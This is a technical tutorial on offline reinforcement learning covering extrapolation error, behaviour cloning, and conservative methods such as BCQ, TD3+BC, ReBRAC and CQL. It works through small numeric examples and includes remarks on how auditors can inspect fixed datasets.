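# Offline reinforcement learning: how a fixed dataset shapes the learned policy, and why this matters for oversight

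## What is offline reinforcement learning?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make decisions entirely from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. The data might come from doctors, the controller of a cooling plant or an earlier version of the same software. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts, often millions of times. An offline algorithm cannot try actions during training. It must use the dataset to produce a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation.

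### The decision problem

Online and offline methods start from the same mathematical description, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- A state s describes the situation at one moment. In a hospital it might hold a patient's blood pressure, temperature and latest test results.
- An action a is something the decision-maker can do there, such as giving a particular dose of a drug.
- The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′. The same dose may bring one patient's fever down and do nothing for another's.
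- The reward r(s, a) is a number that scores the step. A robot arm might earn 1 when it sets a cup on a shelf, lose 1 when it drops the cup, and get 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cup shelved three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real records often break this assumption, for example when a patient's chart leaves out an allergy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) notes that most work in the field makes the assumption anyway.

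The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards. A robot that drops the cup at the first step and shelves it at the third has a return of −1 + 0.81 = −0.19. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms get there through Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then following the policy. For a patient with low blood pressure, the Q-value of "give fluids" therefore includes the complications that may follow days later. Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

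Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is an average over the next state s′ and over the action a′ that the policy picks there. Suppose closing a gripper earns nothing now but leads to a state where the policy's next action is worth 0.8. Closing the gripper is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For the best possible policy, the highest Q-value in s′ replaces the average over a′. An algorithm does not have the true Q-values, so it trains its estimate for one state on its own estimate for the next. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

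### The dataset, and four settings that people confuse

An offline algorithm takes a set of transitions as input. Each transition records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions from one run, such as one patient's hospital stay. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions. In hospital records, it is a blend of all the doctors who treated those patients, and nobody could write it down as a formula.

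| Setting | Source of the data | New data during training? | Uses reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The current policy, afresh after each update | Yes | Yes |
| Off-policy learning with a growing buffer | The current policy and its earlier versions | Yes | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | A behaviour policy, often unknown | No | Yes |
| Behaviour cloning | A behaviour policy, often unknown | No | No |

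"Off-policy" and "offline" are easy to confuse. An off-policy algorithm can learn from transitions that a different policy produced, so in principle it can also learn offline, from a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this by filling the replay buffer with the dataset and collecting no new samples. But Prudencio and colleagues explain that the designers of these algorithms relied on further interaction to correct mistakes. If a robot learning online overrates an awkward grasp, it will try the grasp, drop the cup and lower its estimate. A robot learning offline can't try the grasp, so its estimate stays too high. This extrapolation error is the main technical problem of the field.

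Behaviour cloning also works from a fixed dataset, but it is supervised learning. The algorithm learns to predict the recorded action from the state, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from an image. If doctors gave a certain drug to 70% of the patients in some state, the cloned policy gives it 70% of the time in that state, regardless of how those patients fared.

### Why learn from records at all

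In some fields, a policy can't be trained by trial and error. Levine and colleagues give medicine as the obvious case, since no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat a patient. Fusion research has a similar problem, because experiments on the real machine are costly and risky. Sina's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器* (2026) describes RL4F, an offline benchmark from the University of Hong Kong and Carnegie Mellon University for fusion plasma controllers.

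In other settings, the objection to exploration is its financial cost. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) set the bonuses that an app pays people for watching advertisements. Every exploratory bonus costs real money, and a policy that has not settled can annoy users as well as lose money.

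Hospitals already keep treatment histories, and companies store conversations with customers. Old data are useful even in robotics, where trials are often feasible. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that learns to make onion and carrot soup from its records of making two other soups, one with onions and one with carrots. The usual alternative is to train in a simulator, but that requires building one that is accurate enough.

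### Joining two poor trajectories

Offline reinforcement learning can produce a good policy from a dataset that contains only mediocre behaviour. A small maze shows how, simplified from an example in *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

The dataset contains two walks. One goes from the start through a junction to a dead end, for a return of 0. The other goes from a side door through the same junction to the goal, and its last step earns a reward of 1. Neither walk goes from the start to the goal.

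We set γ to 0.9 and every Q-value to 0, then update the Q-values for the four recorded transitions in rounds. In each round, we replace each Q-value with the recorded reward plus 0.9 times the highest Q-value in the next state, using the values from the previous round. After one round, turning towards the goal at the junction is worth 1 and everything else is still worth 0. After two rounds, walking from the start to the junction is worth 0.9, because the best action at the junction is now worth 1. Further rounds change nothing. A policy that always picks the recorded action with the highest Q-value goes from the start to the junction and on to the goal, which researchers call stitching.

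A cloned policy does worse. The dataset has one record of each turn at the junction, so the clone reaches the goal half the time, and its expected return from the start is 0.45. If 99 people had turned into the dead end and one towards the goal, the clone would reach the goal 1% of the time. The Q-values would not change, so one record in a hundred would determine what the offline policy does at the junction, which matters when checking such policies. A single record is reliable here because the maze is deterministic. Where outcomes are random, a single good result may be luck, and Prudencio and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour.

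Cloning only the best trajectories does not solve the problem. In the maze, that would leave only the walk from the side door, which doesn't show what to do at the start. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) reports a similar test on a dataset where half the trajectories were detours to the goal and half were partial paths. A policy cloned from the top 10% of trajectories could not beat the returns already in the data.

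The Decision Transformer, a more sophisticated form of imitation, also gets stuck. It is a sequence model that imitates recorded actions given the return that followed them, so a user can ask for a high return at run time. If the user asks for 0 at the start of the maze, the model goes to the junction and then, because the requested return is still 0, to the dead end. If the user asks for 1, the output is unreliable because no recorded run from the start had that return. *QHyer* (2026) includes a picture of the same contrast in a larger maze, where a simulated ant robot wanders off under the Decision Transformer but reaches the goal under implicit Q-learning, a method that learns values.

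The maze is a limited example, partly because its walks cross at exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that this almost never happens outside small problems. They also trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then tested them on moves to the diagonally opposite quarter and, separately, on moving more boxes than they ever had in training. Methods that learn from complete returns, without bootstrapping, could also recombine their experience. Bootstrapping helped somewhat, but the size of the network mattered much more. These agents collected their own data online, so the result may not carry over to fixed datasets. Still, it suggests that bootstrapping only partly explains how agents with large networks recombine experience.

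The other reason is that cloning is sometimes as good as any other method. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that when a perfect expert produced the data, no offline algorithm can improve on cloning by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. When the data are flawed, their error bound for cloning contains a term that does not shrink as the dataset grows, whereas their bound for a cautious offline algorithm shrinks towards zero, provided that the data cover what the best policy would do. Their experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games mostly agree with these results, and offline learning clearly outperformed cloning when rewards were rare or the data noisy. Earlier comparisons by other groups had favoured cloning in some cases and offline learning in others.

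### From "batch" to "offline"

The round-by-round calculation in the maze is a tabular version of fitted Q-iteration. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) set out this method for problems too large for a table. Each round is treated as an ordinary regression problem. The inputs are the recorded state-action pairs, and the targets are the recorded rewards plus the discounted best value of the next state, as estimated in the previous round. Any regression method can be used, and the paper used ensembles of decision trees. The idea built on Gordon's fitted value iteration from the 1990s and on Ormoneit and Sen's 2002 work with kernel methods.

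Ernst and colleagues called the setting "batch mode", in contrast to online learning, where the agent can revise its policy at every step. Much of the work of that period used data collected by choosing actions uniformly at random. This method samples a wide range of actions, but hospitals and factories don't choose actions this way.

The name "batch reinforcement learning" caused confusion because "batch" also means the examples a neural network processes in one update. Some researchers tried to fix this by using the terms "pure" and "growing" batch learning. Interest in the field stayed modest until late 2018, when Fujimoto and co-workers published batch-constrained Q-learning, a method for deep networks that keeps the policy near the recorded actions. Prudencio and colleagues date the field's rapid growth from that paper. Levine and colleagues chose the term "offline reinforcement learning"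 in their 2020 tutorial to avoid the confusion over "batch", and researchers now use their term.

### Where it runs now

Zhao and colleagues describe an advertising system at ByteDance. The state is a summary of the user and recent activity, the action is the size of the bonus, and the reward is the advertising revenue minus the bonus paid. A session usually allows at most 6 to 20 offers over about an hour. The team trained its policy on logs, adding short simulated steps from a learned model of how users respond. In live tests, each with more than 10 million users, the policy raised net profit per user by 8.0% over the existing policy, which was also trained offline. When the team later swapped in a policy trained without the learned model, profit fell by 6.6%.

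*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline-trained controller that ran in a working data centre. During 2,000 hours of experiments, the controller cut cooling energy use by 14 to 21% without breaking any safety or operating limit.

Cases this well documented are rare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers with "real-world" in their description report only simulations or tests on historical data. Companies that use reinforcement learning in production tend to confine it to a small part of an existing system. At Meta, for example, a policy trained from logs adjusts the settings of an existing bidding controller.

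### What the file offers to an overseer

An offline policy learns only from a dataset that is fixed before training begins. An auditor with access can therefore examine the data beforehand. In a medical dataset, for example, the auditor can count how often doctors gave a certain drug to patients over eighty and read what happened to them. An online agent collects its data during training, and that data depends on its own partly trained behaviour, so nobody knows in advance what it will encounter.

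Reading the dataset has limits as a way to check the learned policy. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline ticket sales. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays. If the dataset does not record the season, an algorithm may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets, and a person reading the data could easily make the same mistake. The policy also depends on the choice of algorithm and reward, which the dataset does not include.

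Anyone responsible for a policy trained on a fixed dataset needs to know whether they can use that dataset to predict, before the policy is in use, where its decisions will be sound, and to trace a bad decision back to the records that led to it.

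## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning fail on a fixed dataset?

On a fixed dataset, Q-learning has to estimate values for actions that the dataset doesn't contain, and it then favours the actions whose values it has overestimated. A two-state problem is enough to show this, and later sections return to it.

### The two-step example

Each episode begins in a start state with two actions, A and B. B ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. A gives no reward and leads to a second state, where the actions are L and R. Both end the episode, L with a reward of 0.6 and R with a reward of −1. The discount factor is 0.9. In the dataset's 100 episodes, the behaviour policy took B 90 times and A 10 times, and it always took L after A.

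| State | Action | Times recorded | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 90 | Reward 0.5, episode ends |
| Start | A | 10 | Reward 0, on to the second state |
| Second | L | 10 | Reward 0.6, episode ends |
| Second | R | 0 | Reward −1, episode ends |

The best policy takes A and then L, for a return of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, slightly more than the 0.5 from B. The behaviour policy took A and then L in one episode out of ten.

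Suppose a neural network learns the Q-values. The data give it a reward for B and a reward for L. They give it nothing for R, but the network outputs a number for every action, and for R that number happens to be 1.5. Q-learning then updates the value of A in the same way as in the maze:

Q(start, A) = 0 + 0.9 × max(0.6, 1.5) = 1.35

This is higher than the 0.5 for B, so the policy takes A. In the second state it takes R, because 1.5 is higher than 0.6. The policy's real return is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which is worse than any episode in the dataset. A policy that copied the recorded choices would have averaged about 0.50.

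Taking the maximum over only the actions that the dataset contains for the second state fixes the problem. L is then the only candidate, so A is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The policy then takes A followed by L, which is the best it can do.

The training loss does not reveal the failure. Q-learning adjusts its estimates until each one matches its target, and here the estimates for B, L and A all match exactly. The loss on the dataset is therefore zero, even though the policy loses 0.9 every time it runs.

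### How one bad estimate spreads

The failure takes three steps. The network makes a wrong guess, the maximum selects it, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

The wrong guess comes from generalisation, since a network can estimate the value of an unrecorded action only from what it has learned about other actions and states. This can happen even when all the data come from the best policy. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give an example with two states and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and nothing else earns anything. The best policy takes action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second, which leads back to the first. The dataset contains one record of each of these two steps. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, estimates an action's value from recorded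 uses of the same action in similar states. With a single record per action, it gives each action the same value in both states. At a discount of 0.9, that value is about 5.3 for action 1 and 4.7 for action 0, so the policy takes action 1 in both states and earns nothing in the second.

A guess can also be too low, and then it often does no harm. If the network had put R at −3.5, the maximum would have picked L and the policy would have been right. But low guesses do not cancel out high ones. Suppose the network is equally likely to put R at 1.5 or at −3.5. Its average guess is −1, which is exactly correct. The maximum, though, is 1.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, for an average of 1.05, when the best action in that state is really worth 0.6. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) states the general rule,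 which is that the expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values:

E[max Q̂(s, a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(s, a)]

The problem gets worse as the number of unrecorded actions grows. If each one had an independent 10% chance of looking better than the best recorded action, then with 20 of them the chance that at least one did would be 88%.

Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states. The estimate for R is 2.5 too high, so the estimate for A is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 higher than what the policy really earns after A. The estimate for a state leading to the start state would be off by 0.9 of that, and so on back. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 2.5 would still be about 0.9 a hundred steps earlier. A bad guess about one action can therefore distort decisions even in states with plentiful records.

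In a neural network, the error can also compound. The value estimates share weights, so raising the value of A can raise the values of other actions, which are then used in later targets. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes one way this happens in networks that play Atari games, where raising an action's value in one state tends to raise the value of the same action in other states.

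### Why online learning corrects the mistake

Like the robot with the awkward grasp, an online agent would try R and get a reward of -1. If it moved its estimate halfway towards that reward, the value of R would fall from 1.5 to 0.25. That is below the value of L, so the agent would take L in the next episode. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the agent to try actions it knows little about.

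Offline, none of the 110 transitions contains R. The estimate for R may drift as the network's weights change, but the drift is unrelated to what R does. More data from the same behaviour policy wouldn't help, because that policy never takes R.

Levine and colleagues illustrate this with results that Kumar and co-workers published in 2019. Kumar's team trained a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on fixed datasets from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's return rose at first, then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall, although the curve looks like overfitting. Each round of training computed new targets from estimates that were already wrong, and the Q-values got worse overall.

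### Three causes, and a theorem

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes.

The dataset has no record of action R, so the estimate for R depends on how similar the nearest records are and how well the network generalises from them.

The error called model bias arises when outcomes are random, because the algorithm treats the frequencies of next states in the dataset as their true probabilities. If A in the example instead led to the second state nine times in ten, and otherwise ended the episode with a loss of 5, taking A and then L would be worth slightly less than zero. But ten records of A have a 35% chance of missing the loss, and then even the cautious calculation, which takes its maximum only over recorded actions, gives 0.54. Here more data from the same behaviour policy would help, because every further record of A is another chance to see the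 loss.

The last cause is training mismatch. Training normally draws transitions uniformly from the dataset, so the network fits common situations best. In the two-step example, 90 of the 110 transitions are records of B and only 10 come from the second state. A policy that takes A spends half its steps in the second state, where the network has had the least training data. Giving those records more weight can help, but it cannot supply missing records.

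For problems small enough to fit in a table, the same researchers prove exactly what Q-learning learns from a fixed dataset. It finds the optimal values for a different decision process, which the dataset and the table's starting values define together. The new process has the same states and actions as the real one, with two changes:

- For a recorded state-action pair, the probability of each next state is its share of the records. If 7 of 10 records of an action lead to some state, the probability is 0.7.
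- An unrecorded pair always leads to an extra state where the episode ends. Its reward is whatever value the table held for that pair before training began.

The result follows because drawing records at random from the dataset forever produces the same next states, in the same proportions, as acting in this new process. Q-learning never updates an unrecorded state-action pair, so the pair keeps its starting value, exactly as if the action ended the episode and gave that value as its reward. The usual proof that Q-learning converges then applies to the new process.

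In the two-step example, a starting value of 1.5 for R defines a process where R actually gives a reward of 1.5. Taking A and then R is the best policy for that process, so Q-learning has correctly solved the wrong problem. With a starting value of 0, the same algorithm and data would have produced the right policy. But 0 is not a safe choice in general, because if every reward were negative, an untried action valued at 0 would look better than any recorded action.

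An auditor therefore needs the starting values as well as the dataset, the algorithm and the reward. The auditor could look up the starting values in a table, but a neural network has no separate entry for R. Its estimate for R depends on the initial weights, the architecture and every update made for other actions.

The theorem also shows that a policy's values estimated from the dataset are correct for any rewards only if the recorded proportions match the true probabilities everywhere the policy goes. When outcomes are not random, one record of each step is enough. This is why 10 records of A followed by L were enough, and why 90 records of B did not make R safer.

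### Failure on good data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values, and gave an offline agent three kinds of data:

- In the "final buffer" test, an online agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions. The offline agent then learned from everything the online agent had experienced.
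- In the "concurrent" test, an online and an offline agent trained side by side on the same data. Only the online agent's actions produced that data, this time with less noise.
- In the "imitation" test, a fully trained agent supplied a million transitions of expert behaviour.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent result is the most surprising because the offline agent fell well behind in every trial, even though both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records. The researchers attribute the gap to the agents' different initial policies. When the online agent acted on its overestimates, the buffer recorded what happened, but the offline agent never got to test its own.

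On the expert data, the agent failed to learn the task at all. It soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others with higher estimated values, and the estimates diverged. Expert data contains hardly any mistakes, so it holds little evidence that other actions turn out badly. In the two-step example, an expert would take A and then L in all 100 episodes. With the same guess for R, Q-learning would still end up with −0.9, while a clone would earn the full 0.54. In the Hopper tests, too, cloning did best on the expert data. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which the next section explains, was the only method to match or beat the data-collecting policy every time.

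Hopper's actions are continuous, so any dataset leaves nearly all of them untried. Three standard algorithms also did poorly on fixed datasets from Atari games, which have at most 18 actions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, collected 10 million transitions from a single, partly trained agent in each of nine games. The best of the algorithms generally scored below that agent, even though the agent deliberately made some random moves.

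Other results are more favourable to ordinary methods. Agarwal and co-workers, also in 2019, used an Atari agent's entire 50-million-step training history and found that standard algorithms could do about as well offline as online. Levine and colleagues mention QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably. The Atari algorithms probably succeeded because a training history includes the mistakes of many earlier versions of the agent. In the two-step example, such a history would probably contain R. Variety reduces the risk of failure but doesn't remove it, since the offline agent still failed on the first Hopper dataset, which was also a varied training history.

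### When the policy reaches unfamiliar states

A learned policy can reach unfamiliar states as well as choose unfamiliar actions. Levine and colleagues explain that these two kinds of distribution shift cause errors at different times. The algorithms they discuss estimate values only at recorded states during training, so a shift in states has no effect until the policy starts to act. In the two-step example, the second state appears in 10% of the recorded episodes, but a policy that takes A reaches it every time. If R led to a third state instead of ending the episode, the policy would reach a state that the dataset does not cover at all.

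Behaviour cloning makes this second problem easy to study, because it uses neither a maximum nor bootstrapping. A clone learns from the states the expert visited. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

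*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of why the expected loss grows with the square of the horizon, H. Suppose the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path, and never recovers after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The first mistake can happen at any of the H steps and spoils about H/2 steps on average, so for small ε the expected loss is roughly εH²/2.

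A clone that errs once in a thousand steps and cannot recover from a mistake loses, on average, about 4.9 steps out of 100 and about 18.8 out of 200, nearly four times as many. A clone with the same error rate that recovers at once would lose 0.1 and 0.2 steps. Both would score 99.9% in a test on unseen expert records, so an auditor could not use that test to tell them apart.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone runs, the expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and the clone trains again on the enlarged dataset. After several rounds, the data include the states that the clone's mistakes lead to. The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where T is the horizon and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over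 immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back, so u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as the horizon, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. An offline learner can't use DAgger, because it can't run its policy or ask the expert for labels.

More recent work shows that growth with the square of the horizon is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a clone more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They assume that the clone can represent the expert's policy and applies one rule at all time steps. If the expert is deterministic, the clone's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to the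 horizon, and if the total reward has a fixed cap, the shortfall need not grow at all. Quadratic growth returns when the clone has to learn a separate rule for each time step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clones worse relative to the expert.

For robots, whose actions are continuous, errors can grow much faster than the square of the horizon. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the growth can be exponential, even in a stable system where small disturbances die out by themselves. The result covers any method that learns only from expert data, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the final policy is smooth and deterministic or adds only a fixed kind of noise. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using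 the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose actions would destabilise the other system, so a policy that imitates well enough will destabilise one of them. On a test system built to be hard in this way, applying no control eventually did better than every policy they trained. The theorem describes the worst case, not the usual one, and the walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues showed no such growth although its actions are also continuous.

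Some common robotics techniques partly avoid this problem. One is action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at a time. It seems to help because the policy predicts the expert's actions from past states. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), policies that made a new decision at every step, but based it on a slightly older state, did about as well as chunked ones. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that chunking helps because fewer decisions leave fewer chances to go wrong.

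Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning also avoids the exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states around the expert's usual path. A thousand nearly identical runs would not be spread widely enough, however well the expert performed.

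## How do offline algorithms stay close to the data?

In the two-step example, Q-learning worked once it took the maximum over only the recorded actions. That fix needs a table, where the same states and actions recur and the algorithm can look up which ones are in the dataset. A robot's joint torques are continuous, so its policy will almost never consider an action that exactly matches one in the data. Offline algorithms therefore need a rule for which actions are close enough to the recorded ones, and a way to handle the rest.

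### Limiting the choice of actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, replaces the list of recorded actions with a generative model G. This is a network that learns to produce, for a given state, actions like those in the dataset. To choose an action in state s, the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. It draws n candidate actions a₁, …, aₙ from G(s).
2. A further network, ξ, adjusts each candidate by at most Φ in either direction, so as to raise its Q-value.
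3. The policy takes the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value.

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the method is behaviour cloning. As n grows and Φ widens to cover the full range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

The training target uses the same kind of candidates in the next state s′, together with two separately trained Q-networks, Q₁ and Q₂:

target = r + γ · maxᵢ [λ · min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) · max(Q₁, Q₂)]

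Here r is the recorded reward, and both networks score candidate i in s′. Setting λ above one half gives more weight to the lower of the two estimates. The estimates tend to differ most where there is little data, so the target also steers the policy away from poorly covered states.

Sampling more candidates makes BCQ more likely to find a good action, but also more likely to include one whose value is badly overestimated. Suppose that G proposes A in the start state 10% of the time, as in the records, but wrongly proposes R in the second state 1% of the time. With ten candidates, A is among them in 65% of cases and R in 10%. With 100 candidates, A is almost always included, but R is included in 63% of cases, and BCQ then chooses it because of its false value of 1.5. BCQ therefore depends on G having learned the recorded actions accurately, and on a good action lying near the recorded ones.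 It can still learn from noisy records. In one test, an expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise, and BCQ clearly outperformed that demonstrator after training on 100,000 transitions.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without the generative model. They started from TD3, a standard online algorithm that trains a policy network π to output the action with the highest Q-value, and added a behaviour cloning term. The result, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise the average over recorded pairs (s, a) of

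λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The squared term penalizes actions that differ from the recorded action a. The weight λ equals α divided by the average absolute Q-value, with α = 2.5 by default.

Suppose every recorded action in some state is 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the estimated Q-value rises by 2 for each unit of action. If α is 2.5 and the average absolute Q-value is 10, then λ is 0.25 and the policy settles on an action of 0.25. With α = 10, it would choose 1. Because λ is α divided by the average absolute Q-value, multiplying all the rewards by 100 doesn't change the balance between raising the Q-value and copying the data. In the experiments, values of α between 2 and 3 made practically no difference, while 1 and 4 reduced performance on some tasks. Without the cloning term, the algorithm failed on nearly all the datasets except some that contained random actions.

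A squared penalty works badly when the data contain two good actions with a bad one in between. If half the drivers in a dataset swerve left around an obstacle (−1) and half swerve right (+1), the average squared distance to their actions is smallest at 0, which means driving straight into the obstacle.

TD3+BC also restrains only the policy. Its value targets still include the full estimated value of whatever the policy does next, however far that is from the data. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a penalty there too. In their algorithm, ReBRAC, the target is

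r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)²]

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state and â′ is the recorded one. A separate coefficient, β₁, sets the penalty in the policy step. If the policy leaves the data in some state, the states leading there now lose value as well. ReBRAC also has deeper networks and several other engineering changes. On a set of mazes its average score was 77, against 29 for TD3+BC, but Tarasov and colleagues found that raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 was vital there, so the penalties cannot take all the credit.

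A policy that stays close to the recorded actions can still perform inconsistently from one episode to the next. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared its worst score with its average. Scores barely varied for policies trained online with TD3, but they varied widely for every offline algorithm in the comparison, including Fujimoto and Gu's own, even though its policy is deterministic. They suspect that the offline policies generalise poorly to unfamiliar states. An overseer who sees only the average score would miss this variation.

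### Lowering values where data are thin

A different approach lets the policy pick any action but lowers the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly. When the values are stored in a table, the obvious measure of coverage is the number of records, n. The error of an average over n independent outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a natural penalty is c/√n for some coefficient c.

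Take c = 0.5 in the two-step example and apply the penalty at each step. R has no records, so its penalty is infinite and it drops out. The rest is arithmetic:

- B: 0.5 − 0.5/√90 = 0.447
- L: 0.6 − 0.5/√10 = 0.442
- A: 0 − 0.5/√10 + 0.9 × 0.442 = 0.240

The policy takes B and earns 0.5, although A followed by L would earn 0.54. Adding records changes the choice:

| Episodes with A then L | Episodes with B | Penalised value of A | Penalised value of B | Choice |
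|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.240 | 0.447 | B |
| 100 | 900 | 0.445 | 0.483 | B |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.510 | 0.447 | A |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.510 | 0.495 | A |

With B's records fixed at 90, A overtakes it at 106 episodes. If the original behaviour policy keeps collecting data in the same proportions, A needs 384 episodes out of 3,840 to overtake B. The extra episodes repeat the same actions and rewards, so an auditor who read the rewards but ignored the counts could not explain why the policy switched.

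The pessimism is unnecessary in this example, because outcomes are certain and a single record of each step is enough, but the algorithm cannot determine this from the dataset. In the variant where A fails one time in ten with a loss of 5, B is better, and the penalty leads the algorithm to choose B even if none of the ten records of A contains the loss. In the original example, pessimism gives up only 0.04 per episode, while ordinary Q-learning, with its bad estimate for R, ended up 1.4 below B.

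The learned policy depends on the coefficient as much as on the data. With a coefficient below about 0.08, a policy trained on the original 100 episodes would already favour A. With a very large coefficient, the rewards stop mattering and the policy prefers whatever is most common in the records. Designers can't tell from the dataset which coefficient is right.

Neural networks deal with states that never recur, so there is nothing to count. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the training loss instead. It chooses Q to minimise

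α · E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

In the first part of the loss, Q̄(s) is the average Q-value of the recorded actions in s, and the logarithm is a soft maximum, a smooth function that lies just above the largest Q-value. This part is a penalty that grows when some action's Q-value is much higher than that average, and the coefficient α sets its strength. The second part is the usual Q-learning error.

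In the second state of the example, L starts at 0.6 and R at 1.5. The soft maximum is log(e^0.6 + e^1.5) = 1.84, and the bracket is 1.84 − 0.6 = 1.24. A training step at first lowers R and raises L at the same rate, 0.71 times α. The records of L pull its value back to 0.6, but no records hold R up, so it keeps falling. The policy switches to L long before R reaches −3, where the rate is down to 0.03 times α.

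CQL can still penalise actions too heavily even when the data contain them. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a version that penalises the policy's own actions, and show that a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. If the policy always takes one action in a state, and that action makes up a share p of the records there, the deduction is α(1/p − 1) when values are stored in a table. That is 9α for A, which has a tenth of the records, and 0.11α for B. A's estimated value is higher than B's only if α is below 0.0045.

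This deduction depends on the proportions of A and B in the dataset, while the count penalty depends on the number of episodes of each. A dataset with 1,000 episodes of A and 9,000 of B therefore gives the same deductions as the original 10 and 90. Kumar and colleagues' analysis shows that a larger dataset needs a smaller α, but someone has to make that adjustment.

An experiment in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits this account. CQL learned from mixtures of expert and random behaviour on two simulated robots, and its score fell as the random share grew. In states that both behaviours visited, random actions reduce the expert's share of the records without contradicting the expert, so CQL deducts more for copying the expert.

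CQL's published performance also comes partly from implementation changes separate from its main idea, such as a different network architecture and a warm-up phase of pure imitation. When Fujimoto and Gu removed these changes, CQL's scores dropped sharply on many tasks.

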